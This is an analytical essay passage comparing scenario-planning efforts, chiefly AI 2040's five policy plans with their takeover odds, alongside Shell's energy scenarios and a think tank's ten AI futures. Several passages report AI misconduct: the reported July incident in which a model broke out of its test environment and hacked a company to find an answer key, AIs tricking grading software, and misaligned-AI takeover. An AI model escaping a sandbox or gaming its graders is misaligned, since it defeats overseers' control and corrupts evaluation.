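In his foreword to Shell's report, van der Veer wrote that the outcomes of Blueprints "offer the best hope for a sustainable future", whether or not they came about exactly as described. Like AI 2027, he preferred one direction without vouching for every step. But he stated his preference on the opening pages, and elsewhere he drew the practical conclusion himself: "we should explore this route" (van der Veer (2008), in *Shell CEO on oil and energy future*). An article written from inside the company for Engineer Live says that Shell had never before stated a preference among its scenarios, and that van der Veer now repeated this one at every presentation.

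Because Shell made its preference prominent, readers could ask what it stood to gain. Blueprints relies heavily on capturing carbon dioxide from power stations and storing it underground. In the scenario, almost 90% of coal and gas plants in the rich countries of the OECD do this by 2050, though when Blueprints was written the technology was too expensive for any ordinary plant. Shell was developing it, and van der Veer wanted companies to earn carbon credits for the carbon dioxide they stored. The policy may still have been good, but a government that knew Shell was asking for it could check the costs with someone else.

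Readers have tried to infer from the endings which policies AI 2027 supports. One critic saw the slowdown ending as a variation on an OpenAI business plan, because the government hands the leading company its competitors' hardware. Promoting OpenAI seems an unlikely motive, since Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, had left the company over safety concerns. But AI 2027 doesn't state whether it supports the forced sale.

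Shell's bad scenario, Scramble, was also much milder. Most people in it still enjoy strong material progress in the early decades, and the economy grows strongly overall despite a temporary slowdown. Shell described both of its scenarios as feasible and neither as ideal, and used both to test its own strategy. A minister could decide that some of Scramble, such as developing energy at home, was worth having, so it is a more useful comparison than extinction for someone choosing a policy.

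Even so, Shell needed more than two scenarios for its own planning. From September 2008, eight months after van der Veer's article, it used separate scenarios for the financial crisis, one severe but short and the other deeper and longer. Shell's *Signals & Signposts* said the forces behind Scramble and Blueprints were still "fully relevant", and added an unlikely third crisis scenario, Depression 2.0.

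## Scenarios with more than two branches

The AI Futures Project published its next large scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, on 9 July 2026. Thomas Larsen led the work, and four of the six authors had also worked on AI 2027. This time the story has five branches. Plan A is what the AI Futures Project thinks the American government should do, and Plans B, C, D and S are shorter sketches of what it might do instead.

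### The five plans

In the story, AI is the biggest issue of the 2028 presidential election, and in 2029 the winner has to choose a policy. A flowchart shows the options. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the chart's first question is whether America wants to race through an intelligence explosion faster than China can. People who say yes, or who think they have no choice, go on to Plans D, C and B, and those who say no go on to Plans A and S. The chart still begins with a two-way fork, but each side now leads to further choices.

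Plan D stands for "default" or "do nothing". The companies automate AI research and race one another and China at nearly full speed. According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a Japanese AI consultancy's guide to the scenario and its supplements, the companies put at least 1% of their resources into safety. Anything less would be Plan E. Superintelligence arrives about a year after AI automates coding. The scenario refers readers to AI 2027's race ending for the rest of the story.

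In Plan C, "Burn the Lead", America still races but gives up part of its lead for safety. The lead is only about six months, so the slowdown lasts a few months at most. The description of Plan C refers readers to AI 2027's slowdown ending. Both AI 2027 endings, race and slowdown, are now on the racing side of the chart.

Plan B, "Fight China", adds attacks on China's AI programme to lengthen the lead. These could range from very strict export controls to cyberattacks or missile strikes. In the sketch of this plan, the president merges the main American labs into one project, and by 2031 the choice is between handing control to the AIs and escalating towards war.

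In the sketches of all three plans, America first tries to negotiate with China. The talks fail each time because America won't let China verify American compliance. The difference between racing and not racing is whether America lets Chinese inspectors into its datacentres.

In Plan A, the two countries declare their chips in 2029, inspect each other's datacentres and pause all new training runs, while existing models go on serving customers. Research resumes in 2030 under four principles: developers slow down whenever they aren't confident that the next step is safe, they publish nearly all their research, dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders, and either side can have the new datacentres destroyed if the deal collapses. AIs match the top human experts in every field by 2035, and developers stop there for several years to work on alignment.

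Plan S, "Shut it all down", also requires a deal, but the governments use it to halt AI progress indefinitely. The authors are sympathetic to Plan S and think it might be better than their own plan. They recommend Plan A because they expect a shutdown to collapse within a decade or so, after which the race would start again with less alignment research done.

Alexander, who wrote parts of AI 2040 but isn't one of its listed authors, gives precedents for how long such agreements last in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The START and New START nuclear treaties lasted decades but had expired by 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran barely survived two years. He adds that a government could hide perhaps 1.5% of the world's chips, which might be enough to build something dangerous in a little over ten years. If he is right, even a slow plan has a deadline. Kokotajlo said in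 the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that evidence that deals can stay stable for decades would be a strong argument for something much more like Plan S.

### What the plans are worth, in the authors' numbers

Unlike AI 2027, AI 2040 comes with odds. A supplement by Lifland compares the plans, and Hamamoto reports its estimates:

| Plan | From automated coding to an AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Chance that the plan happens |
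|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C, with domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C, with the leading lab acting alone | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

The last column gives the range of answers from five of the authors, and the other figures are Lifland's. They apply if America attempts the plan starting in early 2029. Plan S has no row because Lifland didn't estimate its outcomes. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than B, C or D. Hamamoto wrote the guide with the help of AI and has already corrected several numbers in it, so the table may contain small errors.

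These estimates give a rough idea of what the vote in AI 2027 is worth, with Plan C standing in for the slowdown ending and Plan D for the race ending. If the leading lab slows down alone, the chance of avoiding a takeover rises from 25% to 40%. In the notation used earlier, *s* is 0.40 and *r* is 0.25, so

1 = 0.15 + 0.60 + 0.25

and the choice accounts for only 15 of the 100 points that seem to separate the endings. Moving from Plan C to Plan A would add another 32 points. By Lifland's estimates, then, the most valuable choice was one that AI 2027 had no button for.

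The true value of the October 2027 vote could be lower or higher than 15 points. Agent-4 is already misaligned by then, whereas the estimates for 2029 include worlds in which the AI turns out fine. Removing those worlds would lower both *s* and *r*, but not necessarily by the same amount.

Kokotajlo and Ryan Greenblatt disagree much more about the danger than about the value of slowing down. Kokotajlo puts the chance of a misaligned takeover at about 70% under Plan C and 90% under Plan D, while Greenblatt puts it at about 20% and 45%. Plan C therefore lowers the risk by 20 points in Kokotajlo's estimate and 25 in Greenblatt's. The two sets of estimates rest on slightly different assumptions, so the similarity may be partly luck. Still, people can evidently agree on which plan is better without agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

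The chance of Plan A is harder to state precisely. 80,000 Hours gives 5–20% for Plan A "or something like it", which may explain why its range is higher than the 3–15% in Hamamoto's table. In August, the host of Lawfare's podcast said that Kokotajlo had raised Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered Plan D from 30% to 20%. The reason was an incident in July, when an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face in search of an answer key. Readers can track such changes only because the branches have names and odds.

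Kokotajlo's 15% for total catastrophe under Plan A also looks more optimistic than the supplement, which puts the risk of a misaligned takeover at 19–30%. Both could be right, because a takeover might not kill everyone. Earlier, Greenblatt (2025) ranked five plans by how much political will they needed, and put the risk of takeover at 7% for the most ambitious, a ten-year international slowdown, and 75% for almost no effort. Lifland's figures average over good and bad ways of carrying out each plan, which would make them more pessimistic than an estimate for a plan that goes roughly as intended.

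Multiplying the chance that Plan A happens by its 42% chance of a great future gives about a 1–6% chance of both, so the story in AI 2040 is a poor guide to what to expect. This low figure doesn't count against recommending Plan A, because a government that chose the plan would raise the chance of it happening to 100%.

### Why the authors told a policy as a story

In the AI Futures Project's "scenario scrutiny" method, someone with a policy proposal tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which the proposal succeeds. If the story is hard to write, the proposal probably has a lower chance of success or worse side effects than it seemed to. The group thinks advocates rarely do this because it might expose problems with their favourite policies, and that doing it to a rival's policy is a lot of work for little gain.

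If a slowdown ends suddenly, the intelligence explosion that follows could be faster than the one it delayed. After some years of Plan A, the world might have 10 or 100 times as many AI chips as when the plan began. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, compares the extra chips to dry tinder. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times the computing power makes research about three times as fast, so a hundredfold increase would make it about ten times as fast. An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2029 might then take five or six weeks.

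AI 2040's answer is "mutually assured compute destruction". New datacentres have kill switches that both governments can use. In case someone tampers with the switches, China also builds its datacentres in Canada and America builds its own in Mongolia, where the other side could easily seize them. The owner would destroy the chips rather than lose them, which would return everyone to roughly the computing power of 2029. The proposal is odd, but a plan only to slow down would have left the problem unsolved.

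Kokotajlo would like policymakers to go further and play war games against their plans, as armed forces do. He gave Lawfare the example of the Battle of Midway. In one Japanese war game before the battle, the player commanding the American fleet kept it waiting to the north and wrecked the attackers. The planners dismissed this result because they thought the Americans wouldn't know they were coming. The Americans did know, and the real attack ended in much the same way.

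The AI Futures Project has run about 100 tabletop exercises, and about ten of them started from Plan A. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that these went much better on average, but that several failed. In one, the governments limited computing power without making research transparent. Few people could work with the AIs, so alignment made little progress. A new administration then removed the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. Something like this happened about twice. In another game, developers solved alignment, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

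The failures support the authors' emphasis on transparency, though a few games are weak evidence. The games can't show whether a deal is likely, because the Plan A players start with both governments interested in one.

Alexander describes a similar limit in the written story. America "makes only good choices", while every other country behaves as the authors think it really would, including by trying to thwart America. This improves on AI 2027's slowdown ending, because the authors assume a policy and predict its effects instead of assuming a good outcome. But the main story still ends well, and Lifland gives such a future only a 42% chance under Plan A.

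A side branch covers the failure the authors consider most likely, in which regulators approve a dangerous AI because they wrongly think it is safe. AI 2027 had no ending like this.

Mixing recommendation and prediction can also confuse readers. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who commented on drafts, complained that readers can't easily tell which parts are goals and which are there for realism. Kokotajlo agrees that the team could have been clearer. For example, the government in the story pays every American adult a dividend from the profits of automation, starting at $45,000 a year, while people abroad get an average of $1,200. The team recommends a dividend and some foreign aid, but the ratio between the two amounts is only a prediction of what American politics would allow. The team's supplement sorts the story's assumptions, which helps readers who open it.

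AI 2040 also covers its five branches very unequally. Plan A has a year-by-year story to 2040, while the others have short sketches, two of which have their endings in AI 2027. The PDF is already 90 pages long, and five equally detailed stories would make it far longer. But a reader who wants to apply scenario scrutiny to Plan S, the one alternative the authors think might be better than Plan A, has much less detail to examine.

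### Ten endings from two variables

The scenarios in AI 2040 differ mostly in what governments do, while those from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, differ in how the technology and the industry turn out. CFG's scenarios are meant to help policymakers test a policy against futures they can't choose.

The method in CFG's *The future of AI* starts with two questions. Does automated research lead to rapid progress towards fully autonomous AI, or does progress level off and leave narrower tools? And does one dominant actor control advanced AI, or do several compete? The answers can be combined in four ways, but CFG has five scenarios because it also considers other factors. Each scenario splits into two paths, giving ten endings.

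The Plateau scenario covers a future that AI 2027 leaves out. Companies run short of good training data. They train AIs on tasks that software can mark, but the AIs learn to trick the software. Investment dries up, and by early 2027 the leading company, FrontierAI, is betting on one last enormous training run.

If the run disappoints, the scenario ends in what CFG calls "A bright winter". AI stocks crash and many start-ups fail, but cheap and useful AI spreads and people have time to adapt. If the run succeeds, the scenario ends in "Decentralised mayhem". A competitor called OmniAI soon builds something similar and lets anyone download it. Hackers remove its safeguards in December 2027, and a wave of automated attacks hits shops, logistics networks and local governments.

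In this pair, the better ending follows a technical failure, and both endings have winners and losers. People in the bright winter put up with more cybercrime, while the mayhem eventually pushes governments to build proper defences. Neither ending is as extreme as those of AI 2027. The fork is also different in kind, because it depends on whether a training run works rather than on a vote.

Another scenario, Big AI, adds a future in which AI works well and obeys its owners, but the owners cause the harm. Deepfake scandals lead America to restrict open models, which anyone can download and modify. A few companies then take over the market. In one ending, AI workers drive growth but leave human workers behind. In the other, called "Silicon blackmail", even governments can't challenge the companies.

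A policymaker could use the set to assess, for example, a ban on releasing powerful open models. The ban would prevent most of the harm in Decentralised mayhem. But in the bright winter it would remove the free competitors that keep prices low, and in Silicon blackmail it would strengthen companies that already have too much power. A policymaker who had read only one of these stories might feel sure about the ban, but after reading all three might prefer to fund cyber defence, which is useful in every one.

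The method also has drawbacks. Each scenario still ends in a pair, and readers can tell from names like "A bright winter" and "Decentralised mayhem" which ending to hope for before they start. The pairs also combine several causes. In Decentralised mayhem, the training run succeeds, OmniAI releases its model, hackers defeat the safeguards and governments ignore the warnings. Any of these might account for the damage, so comparing the two endings won't show which cause mattered most.

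The ten endings are also not equally likely. CFG chose its scenarios partly to provoke thought, and events have already moved away from Plateau, in which progress has flattened by late 2026. In July 2026 Kokotajlo was still describing exponential growth in the companies' revenues and in the length of the coding tasks that AIs could finish alone. An unlikely scenario can still be useful for testing a policy, but readers who want to know what will happen need probability estimates from another source.

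### How many scenarios planners use

Gill Ringland's handbook *Scenario Planning: Managing for the Future* describes what Shell learned from using different numbers of scenarios. According to an extract on the business blog Business901, four scenarios encouraged people to think in different directions and were useful for creating a vision. With three, people expected one to be "the forecast". With two, Shell could develop very distinct worlds, which didn't have to be a good one and a bad one.

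The trouble with three scenarios is that if they are high, middle and low, most people will plan for the middle one and treat the others as error bars. The blogger who quotes the passage had always preferred three, and gives the example "worst case, most likely, best case", where the middle label is already a forecast.

Shell's experience suggests that two scenarios can work if both worlds are credible and neither is simply the good one. AI 2027 has two endings, but it falls short of the second condition because nearly everyone dies in one of them. The four South African scenarios from Mont Fleur fit what Shell found about sets of four, though three of them are warnings and one is plainly the goal.

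This is the impression of one company's planners, reported in a handbook, and the extract gives no supporting data. Shell's managers also met these scenarios at work, where someone could explain how to use them, while members of the public who find a scenario online have no such help. It seems reasonable to conclude from Shell's experience that the differences between scenarios matter at least as much as the number of them, but not that four is the right number.

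More branches can also mislead. AI 2040's flowchart has five buttons, and the experiments on categories suggest that some readers will lean towards giving each plan a 20% chance. That would make Plan A seem as likely as Plan D, although every author who gave estimates thinks Plan D is the most likely of the five.

### What readers kept

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, predicted that most people who discussed the plan wouldn't read it and would reduce it to about five ideas. The first four were proposals to slow down AI, make a deal with China to do so, monitor the world's computing power, and use mutually assured compute destruction. The fifth was that things will still move very fast. His list doesn't include the authors' comparison of several plans.

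Axios's coverage matched the start of that list. Its headline described a "new warning" that calls for slowing the race to superintelligence, and its opening reduced the advice to "slow everything down", which Zvi called "not technically wrong" but easy to misread. The rest of the article described the deal, so readers who stopped at the top were the most likely to come away with a single phrase.

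Some readers missed the alternatives and also misunderstood Plan A itself. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok summarized it as "pause and let us figure out what to do". Larsen replied that the plan recommends scaling quickly to AIs as capable as top human experts and pausing only then. Tabarrok answered that its first principle is still to buy time. Kokotajlo considers this an innocent confusion because Plan A does include two real pauses, one of about six months in 2029 and another in the late 2030s. The mistake that frustrates him most is the belief that the team wants a single global regulator. In Plan A, each country regulates its own companies, and other countries can see what it is doing.

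More branches and numbers give readers more information but also more to mix up, and careful readers had trouble too. Hamamoto first reported the 42% in Lifland's table as the team's estimated chance of success, but it is the estimated chance of a great future if America attempts Plan A. The first version of the guide also called Plan S extreme, although the authors are sympathetic to it. Hamamoto later corrected both errors.

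Some coverage did include the other plans. Hamamoto's guide explains all five, and the Lawfare host took listeners through the flowchart, but both had far more room than a news story. Kokotajlo had only a few minutes when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in September, too little time to cover most of the branches. He reduced the recommendations to making the AI industry much more transparent and moving computing power away from automating AI research.

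Readers also disagreed about the scenario's audience. In the Effective Altruism Forum's *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, one person doubted that anything so strange would persuade ordinary politicians, while another guessed that their staff would read it. The second person thought the name was clever, because politicians looking for a comprehensive plan will find one called Plan A. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* described the scenario as halfway between a science fiction story and a proposed treaty.

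These reactions suggest that the extra branches changed what people could argue about more than what the public heard. Critics of AI 2040 could name the plan they preferred and say why, whereas critics of AI 2027 had to guess what its authors wanted. But nobody has surveyed ordinary readers of either scenario, and AI 2040 openly makes a recommendation while AI 2027 does not, so the number of branches may not explain the difference.

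### Critics who wanted another branch

Nate Soares of MIRI calls AI 2040 the best concrete vision of a positive future yet written, but doubts that Plan A would work. Soares expects people who work with AIs on alignment to settle on wrong answers, and thinks the plan's best hope is that attempting it would produce evidence alarming enough to make leaders switch to Plan S. A commenter on *What's the plan for Plan A legislation?* wanted to go straight to Plan S, because political momentum seemed to favour it and because handing control to AIs in barely over a decade was "indescribably abhorrent".

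People undecided between those two plans can still support the steps that both require. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which also compares several strategies, separates the ability to halt AI development from the decision to halt it. Under either plan, governments would need to know where the chips are and how to restrict them, so they could build this "off switch" before choosing.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post wanted an option in which the government takes over the AI companies. AI 2040 comes close in Plan B, where the president ends up controlling a merged national project, but that plan also includes sabotage of China, and a government could do one without the other. On Lawfare, Kokotajlo named another option missing from the five, in which America slows down alone and hopes China follows. Within a month of publication, he had come to wish the story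 had started with serious domestic regulation, since China might take a proposal more seriously from a country that had already restrained its own companies.

Other critics objected to what all five plans have in common. Vitalik Buterin pointed out that in every branch, superintelligence arrives by 2040 unless people make an enormous effort to stop it. He would side with the plan's opponents if AI were sure to remain a normal technology, and would lean towards the plan if superintelligence were coming in 2030, but he doesn't know which world we are in. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten would have felt better about Plans A and S if the authors had worried more about AI's self-improvement stalling or slowing down.

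How sure someone has to be depends on what Plan A would cost in a world that didn't need it. Let *p* be the chance that superintelligence is coming soon, and suppose that Plan A would then raise the chance of avoiding a takeover by 47 points compared with Plan D, as Lifland estimates. If superintelligence isn't coming, suppose the plan does as much harm as a *c*-point increase in the risk of takeover. Plan A is then better than Plan D when

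47*p* > *c*(1 − *p*)

For Plan A to be the better choice, *p* has to be above about 10% if *c* is 5, and above about 30% if *c* is 20. The technology writer Ramez Naam considers the plan's controls on computing a recipe for authoritarianism, so he would choose a high *c*. He also thinks the danger is made up, so he would choose a low *p*. Someone who shared only one of these opinions could still favour Plan A.

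This calculation needs branches for both policy and technology. AI 2040 includes several policies but takes roughly one view of the technology. CFG covers several views of the technology and leaves policy to its readers. Testing all five plans in each of CFG's five scenarios would take 25 stories, or 50 with both endings of each, and few people would read that many.

Buterin suggests making the policy depend on what happens. Both sides would agree now to take a slowdown much more seriously if enough triggers, such as unemployment above 25% or a catastrophic engineered pandemic, occurred by a certain date. Sceptics could accept because they expect the triggers never to happen, and worriers because they expect them to. Zvi likes the idea in theory but asks who would make such an agreement and who would honour it, given how many supposed red lines AI has already crossed with little reaction.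 The triggers could also come too late. In Plan D, superintelligence arrives about a year after AI automates coding, and unemployment might not reach 25% before then.
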